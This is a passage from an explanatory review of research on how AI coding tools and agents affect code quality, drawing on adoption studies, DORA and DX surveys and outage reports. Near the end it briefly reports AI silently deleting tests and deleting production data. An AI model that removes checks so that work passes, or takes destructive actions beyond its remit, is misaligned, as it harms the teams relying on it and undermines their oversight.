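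The gain in the calculation above depends on reviewers being able to tell which changes hold most of the defects. They caught 24% of the defects, but if the 60 changes they chose had held only half, they would have caught 15%, no better than by skimming everything. Size and file names are imperfect guides to risk. The timeout defect, for example, was a few lines of error handling that could easily pass for routine. Changes that skip human review are also checked only by automated tools. A project with few tests can reasonably exempt a spelling correction in its documentation, but it has little basis for exempting code that no test runs.

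## Repositories over time: does quality fall less where practice is stronger

Researchers can see more of what follows a merge by measuring the same repositories for months before and after the adoption of an AI tool. If they also know how well each project checks its changes, they can test whether adoption does more harm where checks are weak.

### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose a program that inspects code finds these average numbers of warnings in two groups of projects.

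| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopt AI | 400 | 560 | +160 |
| Similar projects that don't | 300 | 360 | +60 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the 60 warnings that the other projects gained without AI from the adopters' 160 new warnings, and attributes the remaining 100 to AI. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 160 to AI. The studies below use percentages instead. Adopters' warnings grew by a factor of 1.4 and the others' by 1.2, and 1.4 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.17, so AI added about 17%.

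To test the claim about weak projects, researchers need eight numbers, four in one such table for projects with strong checks and four in another for projects with weak ones. They then have to compare the two effects.

In practice, projects adopt AI in different months, which researchers call staggered adoption. A project that adopts in June can serve until then as a comparison for one that adopted in March. This also keeps something that affects every project in the same month, such as a holiday, from being mistaken for an effect of AI. But an older way of analysing such data also compares new adopters with projects that already use AI, which distorts the result if AI's effect changes over time. The studies below avoid this with a method that uses only the months without AI to estimate how each project normally compares with the others and how each month differs. The method then predicts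 how each adopter would have developed without AI and averages the gap between the prediction and what happened.

Adopters also tend to be busier and faster-growing than other projects. Researchers therefore estimate each project's probability of adopting from its age and recent activity, and match every adopter with non-adopters that had a similar probability. They also test whether the two groups were already diverging before adoption. Matching can use only what the researchers can observe, and these studies did not match on the quality of tests or review.

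### After projects adopt Cursor or coding agents

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that can change many files and run commands. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, identified 806 GitHub repositories whose developers had committed configuration files for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 repositories that had no such files. Most of the repositories that adopted Cursor were small, with a median of three contributors.

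Developers added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but this speed gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed high.

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same method to agents that open whole pull requests. They used repositories from AIDev with at least ten agent pull requests and dated each repository's adoption from the first. They also separated repositories that already had configuration files for an AI code editor from those with no trace of one.

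| Average change after adoption | Cursor (He and colleagues) | Agents, no earlier AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) | Agents, after an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting repositories | 806 | 401 | 117 |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3% (not significant) |

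Across both groups, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that warnings rose by roughly 18% and complexity by roughly 39%. Some of the difference predated the agents, since complexity in repositories that had already used an AI editor was significantly above the expected level two months before the first agent pull request.

More code brings more warnings even if its quality stays the same. In a second analysis that accounted for codebase growth, He and colleagues found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. Most of the overall increase in warnings and complexity therefore seems to come from the larger volume of code, and less of it from a change in the code itself. The same analysis suggests that rising warnings and complexity slow later development, although the researchers think many developers also got frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

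### Why neither measure counts failures

Both studies used measures from SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it. Static-analysis warnings are places where the code breaks one of SonarQube's rules on reliability, maintainability or security. Code complexity here means cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. The score rises with each branch or loop, and rises more when one is nested inside another.

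You could not reliably detect the timeout defect in the online shop from either the complexity score or the number of warnings. A correct version of that code would catch the same error but return a different value, so both numbers could be the same. But an unused variable may count as a warning even though no customer will ever notice it.

This matters even more when comparing strong and weak projects. Tests block code that behaves wrongly, but a convoluted function that works will pass them. Even if a strong test suite stopped 90% of the defects in AI-generated code, warnings and complexity might still rise as much as in a project with no tests.

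Results can also depend on how quality is measured. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java repositories that had adopted agentic tools with 77 matched repositories. It counted architectural smells, which are faults in how parts of a program depend on each other, such as two packages that each need the other. Over about six months, adopters' code grew by 12.8% relative to the comparison group, but the number of smells rose by only 1.1%. The data are compatible with anything from an 8% fall in smells to an 11% rise.

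Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but only because the amount of code grew. Larsen and Moghaddam could not analyze some of the largest projects because their tool ran out of memory. Six months may also be too short for structural problems to develop.

### Repositories with and without instructions for AI

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether practice changes AI's effect. It graded repositories by the files that teams had committed to guide AI tools.

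| Level | What the repository contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | No such files |
| 2 | Rules, tool settings, coding standards or design documents |
| 3 | Named agents with set roles, reusable commands or how-to guides |
| 4 | Workflows that coordinate several agents, or logs of their runs |

A repository's level is the highest one for which it has at least one file. A program classifies the files by name and location. If a file's name doesn't make its type clear, the program compares its text with a description of each type. In a check on 35 repositories, the program gave 34 the same level as human annotators.

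The researchers then graded 509 of the 518 repositories that Agarwal and colleagues had studied and estimated the effect of adopting agents separately for those with and without instruction files. This comparison is useful only for repositories that had not used an AI editor before, of which 182 had instruction files and 214 did not. Among repositories that had used one, 91 had instruction files and only 22 did not, too few for a useful estimate. Limiting the comparison to one group also prevents earlier experience with AI from being mistaken for an effect of the instructions.

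| Average change after adopting agents | No instruction files | Instruction files |
|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added per month | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Complexity rose about twice as much in repositories without instructions as in those with them, and warnings rose 1.7 times as much. Lines added increased more in repositories with instructions, so their smaller rise in complexity didn't come from writing less code. Duplication rose about equally in both groups.

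The complexity gap is large but uncertain. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that complexity and warnings rose significantly in each group, but they don't test the difference between the groups. I used their standard errors for a rough test that treats the two groups' estimates as independent. If the groups responded identically, a complexity gap at least as large as the reported one would appear about one time in five, and a warnings gap at least as large as the reported one about two times in five. The estimates share comparison repositories, so a proper test might give somewhat stronger evidence. The uncertainty is unsurprising, since in Alenezi's simulation, detecting a difference of this kind took hundreds of teams even with perfect records.

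The gap also shrinks when the researchers include repositories that had used an AI editor. Complexity then rises by 54.4% without instructions and 35.9% with them, and warnings rise by 23.0% without and 20.0% with. When the same repositories are divided into all four levels, complexity rises by 54.4% at Level 1 and 39.8% at Level 2, with no significant increase at Levels 3 and 4. We would expect this order if more elaborate practice helped, but the top two levels contain only 23 and 40 repositories.

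### Why instruction files are only a stand-in for discipline

The online shop's strong project would be at Level 1, despite all its checks, if nobody had written instructions for the agent. The weak project could reach Level 2 by committing one page of rules that nobody enforces. The grade also leaves out anything a team keeps outside the repository, such as a review checklist on an internal website.

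Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest three reasons why instruction files might accompany better results. The files may guide the agent directly, for example by telling it to run a style checker before it finishes. Teams that write them may test and review more strictly. Or the files may help a team learn from its experience with agents. Only the second explanation would support the claim about weak checks, and the study can't separate it from the other two.

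Another problem is that the researchers graded each repository as it stood in November 2025, at the end of the study period. Only about seven of the 182 repositories with instructions (3.8%) had any before the month they adopted agents. The grade therefore mostly reflects what teams did alongside or after adoption, and is weak evidence of their earlier habits. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that some teams wrote instructions because quality was falling, which would make the measured gap too small. But teams whose agents were working well may have been more willing to spend time configuring them, which would make the gap too large.

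For these reasons the researchers call their result hypothesis-generating. Nobody assigned the files at random, and teams that had them may also have had more disciplined engineers or better models. The result for warnings is even weaker, because warnings in the repositories without instructions were already above the expected level before adoption.

### How long problems stay in the code

Totals for a whole repository don't show whether anyone later fixes a particular problem. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed individual problems through 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. They selected 302,579 commits whose records name an AI tool, for instance as author or co-author. They compared the changed files just before and after each commit, and attributed a problem to the commit only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. They then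 looked for the same broken rule, with similar code around it, in the latest version of the repository.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 464,900 problems the researchers could track, 105,364 (22.7%) remained in the code. Nearly 90% of the problems they found were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Another 6.0% could make the program behave wrongly, and 4.7% were security problems.

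Of the problems less than three months old, 21.3% survived, compared with 22.8% of those over nine months old. If the older and newer problems were otherwise similar, this suggests that developers remove most problems early and leave the rest in the code.

The most common problem was code that catches every kind of error at once, which can hide failures, as the shop's timeout handler does. In ArchiveBox, a popular web-archiving program, Claude Code wrote a handler that silently ignored any failure to load a file, and a developer fixed it within hours. Elsewhere, the agent Devin wrote a network request in December 2024 with no time limit, so the program could wait forever if the server never answered. That flaw was still in the code when Liu and colleagues checked.

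The survival rate is approximate. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 86% of the reported problems were real and about 85% of the "surviving" or "not surviving" labels were correct. A problem also counts as gone if someone deleted the whole file for an unrelated reason.

Liu and colleagues did not compare AI commits with human-written ones, so the 22.7% doesn't show that problems from AI last unusually long. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. The researchers also did not compare survival between projects with strong and weak review, and they list review intensity and repository maturity as factors to study in later work.

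### No direct test by tests or CI

No published study appears to have grouped projects by the strength of their tests, their use of CI or their required checks and then measured how AI changed code quality in each group. DORA has studied how practices alter AI's effect, but through surveys. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviews 24 empirical studies and lists prompt design, task specification and developer expertise among the key influences. These factors describe the request and the developer more than the project that receives the code. He et al. suggest that mandatory review and testing might limit the harm in companies, but they studied only open-source projects and did not measure either practice.

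Milanese and colleagues divided repositories by how people there handle tests, but they measured what agents do to the tests, not what happens to quality afterwards. The gap between agents and people in updating existing tests is wider in projects where people update them more. In pull requests that change both code and tests, the median gap for tests of the changed code is 2.7 percentage points in the third of repositories where people update such tests least, and 7.4 points in the third where they update them most. A carefully maintained test suite may therefore deteriorate more if agents take over the work, although nobody has shown that this leads to more defects.

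An experiment could avoid many of the problems with comparing real projects. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) describes pairs of repositories that behave identically but differ in how clean their code is, so that agents can attempt the same tasks in both. Researchers could build similar pairs that differ only in their tests.

### What else differs between strong and weak projects

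A study that graded real projects by the strength of their tests would still have to separate the effect of the tests from the effects of everything else that comes with them. Difference-in-differences does not remove differences in how projects respond to AI, and the claim is about those differences.

Skilled developers may write more tests and also give agents clearer tasks. Quality would then fall less in well-tested projects even if the tests caught nothing. Comparing each repository with its own past doesn't remove this bias, because skill at giving agents tasks affects quality only after the team starts using an agent.

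**Project age and size.** Older projects usually have more code, so the same addition is a smaller percentage increase. If an agent adds 5,000 points of complexity, the total rises by 50% in a project that had 10,000 and by 10% in one that had 50,000. The two groups that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared were similar in age, but across all adopters in their study, repositories with instructions had a median of 389 pull requests and those without had 87. Their method, taken from Agarwal and colleagues, adjusts for lines of code, but this may remove only part of such a difference.

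**Model used.** Well-run teams may pay for better models or switch to new ones sooner. This could matter a lot, since Herbold's simulation gives its weakest main tier of agents nearly seven times as many bugs per feature as its strongest. The Cursor study by He and colleagues had no data on which model each project used, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues could not adjust for the models.

**Records of defects.** The results of a study that counted failures instead of warnings would depend on how well each project records its failures. Suppose the number of defects that get past testing and review rises from 20 to 40 a month in a project with weak practices and from 4 to 8 in one with strong practices. If the strong project records all of them and the weak one records only a quarter, the weak project's recorded defects rise from 5 to 10. The recorded increases are then 5 and 4, while the real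 ones are 20 and 4, so most of the difference between the projects is missing from the records.

The percentage increase is still 100% in both projects, as long as the weak project's record-keeping doesn't change. If an AI reviewer starts filing bug reports there and the share of bugs that get recorded doubles to half, recorded bugs rise from 5 to 20, or 300%. Warnings and complexity don't have this problem, because the same program measures them in every repository.

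## Surveys and incidents: what teams report

People who work on the software can report in surveys whether a release failed, which warnings and complexity scores don't show. DORA's annual survey is the main source of the idea that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses.

### DORA's 2024 and 2025 results

DORA's *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025) presents 2024 results in which a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in delivery throughput (how quickly changes reach production) and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability (how rarely releases need repair). The same increase was associated with 3.4% better code quality and 3.1% faster code review.

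This combination surprised DORA because better code and quicker reviews had been associated with better delivery in its earlier surveys. DORA hypothesized that developers who can write more code in the same time may put more of it into each change, and that larger changes are more likely to cause failures. It also suggested that reviews might have been faster because people relied too much on AI or trusted its code too readily.

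In June and July 2025, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Heavier users of AI now reported higher throughput than lighter users, but still more instability. DORA measures instability by the change failure rate and the rework rate, which is the share of deployments that are unplanned and follow an incident in production. Of the ten outcomes studied, only individual effectiveness was more strongly associated with AI adoption than instability was.

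The association between AI use and throughput changed direction between the two surveys. The surveys don't show whether the stability problem grew or shrank, because DORA gave the 2024 results as percentage changes and the 2025 results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. DORA also didn't follow the same teams from one year to the next. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

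### What respondents can and cannot tell DORA

DORA's survey compares different people at one point in time. In 2025, DORA found that among people with similar traits, surroundings and ways of working, those who had adopted AI more reported more instability on average. DORA writes in its summary that AI "increases" instability, but notes in the same report that its results are comparisons and that it can't be sure of the causes.

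The cause could run the other way, since a team that spends much of its time on urgent repairs may turn to AI to catch up. Or a tight deadline may lead a team both to use more AI and to release software before it is ready. DORA adjusts for factors such as company size, the age of the software and how often priorities change, but it cannot adjust for differences that the survey did not measure.

DORA's measure of AI adoption combines how much respondents relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it to solve problems. It doesn't measure the amount of AI-generated code, so a sceptical tester would get a low score even if agents wrote most of the team's code. Because the survey compares one person's habits with a whole team's results, it may understate how strongly a team's use of AI is associated with instability.

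People can also misjudge AI's effect on their own work. DORA cites a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, although the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. Such overestimates could inflate the survey's favourable results on effectiveness and code quality. They are less likely to explain the result on instability, since people who trust AI have little reason to exaggerate its problems.

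### Which practices changed AI's effect

The claim about weak projects requires more than an average difference between heavy and light users. It requires the difference to be larger where checks are weak. Researchers can test this with a model such as

instability = a + b × AI + c × testing + d × (AI × testing).

Here AI and testing are scores, and an average team scores zero on each. Each extra point of AI adoption changes instability by b + d × testing. If b is 0.10 and d is −0.05, an extra point of adoption adds 0.05 to instability for a team whose testing is one point above average and 0.15 for a team one point below. If d is zero, teams with weak tests may still have more failures, but an extra point of adoption adds the same amount to instability for every team.

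To build its AI Capabilities Model, DORA used interviews, expert opinion and earlier research to choose 15 practices that might change how AI affects a team. It found substantial evidence that seven of them do.

| Practice | AI's association is more favourable for | AI's association is less favourable for |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-communicated position on AI | Individual effectiveness, organisational performance, friction at work, throughput (less certain) | |
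| Good internal data | Organisational performance | |
| AI tools with access to internal data | Individual effectiveness, code quality | |
| Strong version control | Individual effectiveness (with frequent commits), team performance (with frequent rollbacks) | |
| Small batches | Product performance, friction | Individual effectiveness |
| Focus on users | Team performance | |
| Good internal platform | Organisational performance | Friction |

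The seven practices include neither automated testing nor CI, and instability is not among the outcomes they changed. The model therefore gives no evidence that AI adds less instability where tests are strong.

It doesn't show that tests are unimportant either. DORA's chapter on the model doesn't name the eight practices that were dropped, so we can't tell whether testing was one of them. Even a dropped practice could have a modest effect. Fifteen practices and ten outcomes make 150 combinations, and some would look important by chance. To guard against this, DORA's analysis assumes from the start that such effects are small, which makes it more likely to miss weak ones.

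Some of the seven practices bear on failures in unexpected ways. AI use had a more positive association with team performance among teams that frequently used rollbacks, which undo a change, but DORA says that relying on rollbacks doesn't directly reduce instability. Teams with better internal platforms (shared tools for building and running software) had slightly more instability overall. DORA suggests that teams take more risks when they can recover easily. In Alenezi's simulation, AI also added more failures when the platform was better.

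For most of the practices in the table, DORA found that AI adoption was associated with clear benefits where the practice was strong and no clear benefit where it was weak. This is milder than the word "amplifier" suggests, since that word implies that AI also makes weak teams worse. AI adoption was associated with harm for only one weak practice. Teams that paid little attention to their users reported worse performance with more AI. That may be an important warning, but it concerns what teams build rather than how they check it.

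### Does weak testing explain the instability?

When they announced the 2025 results, Harvey and DeBellis presented them as confirmation of the theory that more changes lead to instability unless a team has controls such as strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback.

In the survey, heavier users of AI report more instability on average. The theory also predicts that this difference should shrink as testing improves, but DORA hasn't published a result that tests this prediction. The full report is more cautious than the announcement. It considers whether established technical practices are still enough, even for teams that follow them strictly, and says the survey data can't easily explain why instability persisted while other outcomes improved.

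The theory is still plausible, since more defects will get past the same tests if more changes are defective. But larger changes, poorly understood code and pressure to release early could produce the same average result, and some of these would also harm teams with good tests.

The announcement adds that teams with fast feedback and loosely coupled systems (whose parts can change independently) gain from AI, while teams with slow, tightly connected systems see little or no benefit. In an Adidas pilot described in the full report's foreword, teams with fast feedback became 20% to 30% more productive, while teams that depended on a central business system saw little or no gain. Adidas measured commits, pull requests and the speed of feature delivery, so the pilot is evidence of where AI speeds up work but not of where it causes fewer failures.

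### The "instability tax" in DORA's 2026 report

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) turns the earlier findings into a way to estimate the return on investment in AI. It describes a temporary fall in productivity after adoption and calls automated testing and CI "keys" to recovering from it. It also subtracts an "instability tax" for the cost of extra failures. InfoQ (2026) points out that the evidence for this tax comes from the 2025 survey. Harvey's talk *AI is an Amplifier* (2026) is based on the same survey.

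DORA calculates the cost of failed releases as

deployments per year × change failure rate × hours to recover × cost per hour.

In its example, a company makes 50 deployments a year before adopting AI, and 5% of them fail. Afterwards it makes 56, and 6% fail. Each failure takes four hours to fix and costs $100,000 an hour, so the yearly cost of failures rises from $1 million to $1.344 million.

The rise from 5% to 6% is an assumption, not a measured effect of AI, and DORA describes the whole calculation as a high-uncertainty estimate.

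The formula does show why the same percentage increase costs a weak team more. Suppose another company's failure rate rises from 20% to 24%. The relative increase is the same, but the extra cost is about $1.4 million, or about $4.1 million if the company also takes 12 hours to recover from each failure.

### DX's figures for 2026

DX, which sells software for measuring engineering work, has more recent data. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* combines survey answers with records from more than 500 organisations that use DX's platform, and its latest figures cover April to June 2026.

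| Measure | Change since the third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pull requests per engineer per week, adjusted for complexity | from 1.42 to 1.94 (+37%) |
| Code maintainability, as developers rate it | +3.8% |
| Change confidence, as developers rate it | −6.1% |

Change confidence, or how much developers trust that their changes won't break anything, fell even though developers found the code easier to understand and modify. Reock says these two ratings usually move together. In DORA's surveys, heavier users of AI similarly reported better code but less stable releases.

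Confidence would fall if developers trusted their tests less, but DX didn't ask why it fell. Pull requests nearly doubled in size while AI use spread, and developers said they were less likely to work in small steps. Either change could make people nervous about a release, even with good tests. Builds and tests also took longer, which may have encouraged developers to put more into each change.

DX reports that many organisations' change failure rates moved by as much as three percentage points in either direction. The industry benchmark for the rate is 4%. Reock says the rate was already volatile before AI and that AI has made the swings larger.

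Some of these swings could be chance. A company with 50 deployments a quarter and a true failure rate of 4% would average two failures a quarter. But in about 27% of quarters it would have either no failures or at least four, giving a measured rate of 0% or at least 8%. A company with 1,000 deployments a quarter would almost never see a three-point swing by chance. Readers can't tell how many of the swings reflect a real change in quality without knowing the number of deployments behind each rate.

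DX can't separate AI's effect from other trends because more than 90% of developers in its data use AI, which leaves no suitable comparison group. It breaks its results down by company size, industry and region, but not by the quality of tests or CI. The organisations all chose to pay for a measurement platform, so teams that monitor their work poorly are probably underrepresented.

Developers in traditional industries, such as retail and manufacturing, rated their software quality at about 77% to 79%, compared with 72% to 73% at technology companies. Traditional companies also shipped fewer pull requests per engineer. These differences aren't evidence that AI did more harm at technology companies, because the gap in ratings appeared in every quarter and developers in the two groups may judge quality by different standards.

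### Surveys of AI-linked outages

In July and August 2026, Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop critical software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months.

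The 81% figure counts companies with at least one incident, and large companies release many changes, so it doesn't show how often a change leads to an incident. If incidents occurred independently and at the same average rate in every company, 81% would have at least one when the average was about 1.7 in six months. That would be one incident in about 3,000 changes for a company that released 5,000 changes in that time, and one in about 300 for a company that released 500.

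"Linked to" is also broad. It could cover a defect an agent wrote, a correct change a person deployed badly, or an existing outage that lasted longer because an AI tool misdiagnosed it. To compare AI-generated code with human-written code, Undo would have needed to ask about incidents linked to each, and how many changes of each kind the companies had released.

Undo also has a commercial interest in showing that AI-generated code is hard to debug, but its survey is still reasonable evidence that such incidents are common in large organisations. A survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, points to similar worries. In *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, Pogorelec (2026) says that teams reported pressure on reviews and concerns about reliability.

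### Two figures often credited to DORA

The finding that developers who use AI merge 98% more pull requests comes from Faros AI, although articles often attribute it to DORA's 2025 survey. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* presents it as the company's own finding, published two months before DORA's report. Articles also often credit the survey with finding that reviews take 91% longer. That figure probably comes from the same Faros AI work, since people usually quote the two together.

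The mix-up matters because Faros analysed telemetry, data that software tools record automatically, while DORA asked people about their work. A reader who credits both sets of results to DORA may think a single study measured a surge in pull requests and linked it to unstable releases.

Faros also found that organisation-wide delivery measures stayed flat, even though individual developers completed more tasks and merged more pull requests. This is consistent with a bottleneck after the code is written, which could be in review, testing or release approval.

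### What an incident can show

Individual accounts can supply details that surveys leave out. Gene Kim, a researcher who worked on DORA's early surveys, says in the foreword to DORA's 2025 report that he has seen AI silently delete tests, break functions and delete production data. He and his co-author Steve Yegge have also seen outages and deleted code repositories. They blame engineering habits that worked only at the old speed.

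These examples show that such failures happen, but not how a team with better checks would have fared, because Kim doesn't say which tests, permissions or reviews were in place. A deleted test, for instance, might get past a reviewer in one project and trigger an automatic block in another.

A useful incident report would trace the change through every check. For the unpaid order in the online shop, it would cover the missing timeout test, the CI rerun, the four-minute review and what the team changed afterwards. Adding a timeout test would stop the same defect from returning, but it wouldn't make CI reliable or give reviewers more time.

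Even this account would not show that AI caused the incident, since the same checks would have missed the same lines from an employee. The incident would be good evidence of weak checks in the project, but no evidence that AI-generated code is riskier. To blame AI, investigators would need some sign that a person was less likely to have made the mistake, or that AI had weakened one of the checks.

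AI is especially easy to blame for failures when most companies use it. DX found that AI wrote 52.7% of the code in its data. If AI-generated and human-written code were equally likely to fail, about 53 of every 100 failures would start in AI-generated code. A link between AI and a failed release is even weaker evidence when the release contains several changes. Suppose AI writes 52.7% of changes and each release contains four, chosen at random. About 95% of releases would include at least one AI-generated change, so almost every failed release would include one too.

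Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The increase prompted Spotify to review its quality controls, and it changed its testing, its capacity for rolling back releases, and its observability (the tools that show engineers how live software is behaving). Spotify evidently thought its existing controls needed to change as volume grew. Its response is a reason for other companies to review their own controls, but it isn't evidence that Spotify's failure rate had risen.

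### Why published cases cannot give a rate

Researchers can't use published cases to calculate how often AI-generated changes cause outages. They would need the number of outages and the number of changes, but most failures and most harmless changes are never publicly reported.

Uneven news coverage can also distort comparisons. Suppose AI-generated changes cause 100 outages in a year, and the same number of human-written changes also cause 100. If journalists report 20% of the outages linked to AI and 2% of the others, readers will see 20 stories about outages from AI-generated code and two about outages from human-written code. AI-generated code will look ten times as risky, although the outage rates are equal.

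A different distortion can affect comparisons between strong and weak projects, because strong projects may publish, as well as record, a larger share of their failures. Suppose a group of strong projects has 10 outages and publishes accounts of half of them, while a group of the same number of weak projects has 60 and publishes accounts of 5%. Readers will find five accounts from the strong projects and three from the weak ones, even though the weak projects had six times as many outages.

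Success stories are also a skewed sample. A company that completes a large AI-assisted project may credit its test suite, and the tests may well have caught many mistakes, but companies with equally good tests whose projects failed have less reason to publish. To learn how much the tests helped, researchers would have to choose the projects before anyone knew how they would turn out.
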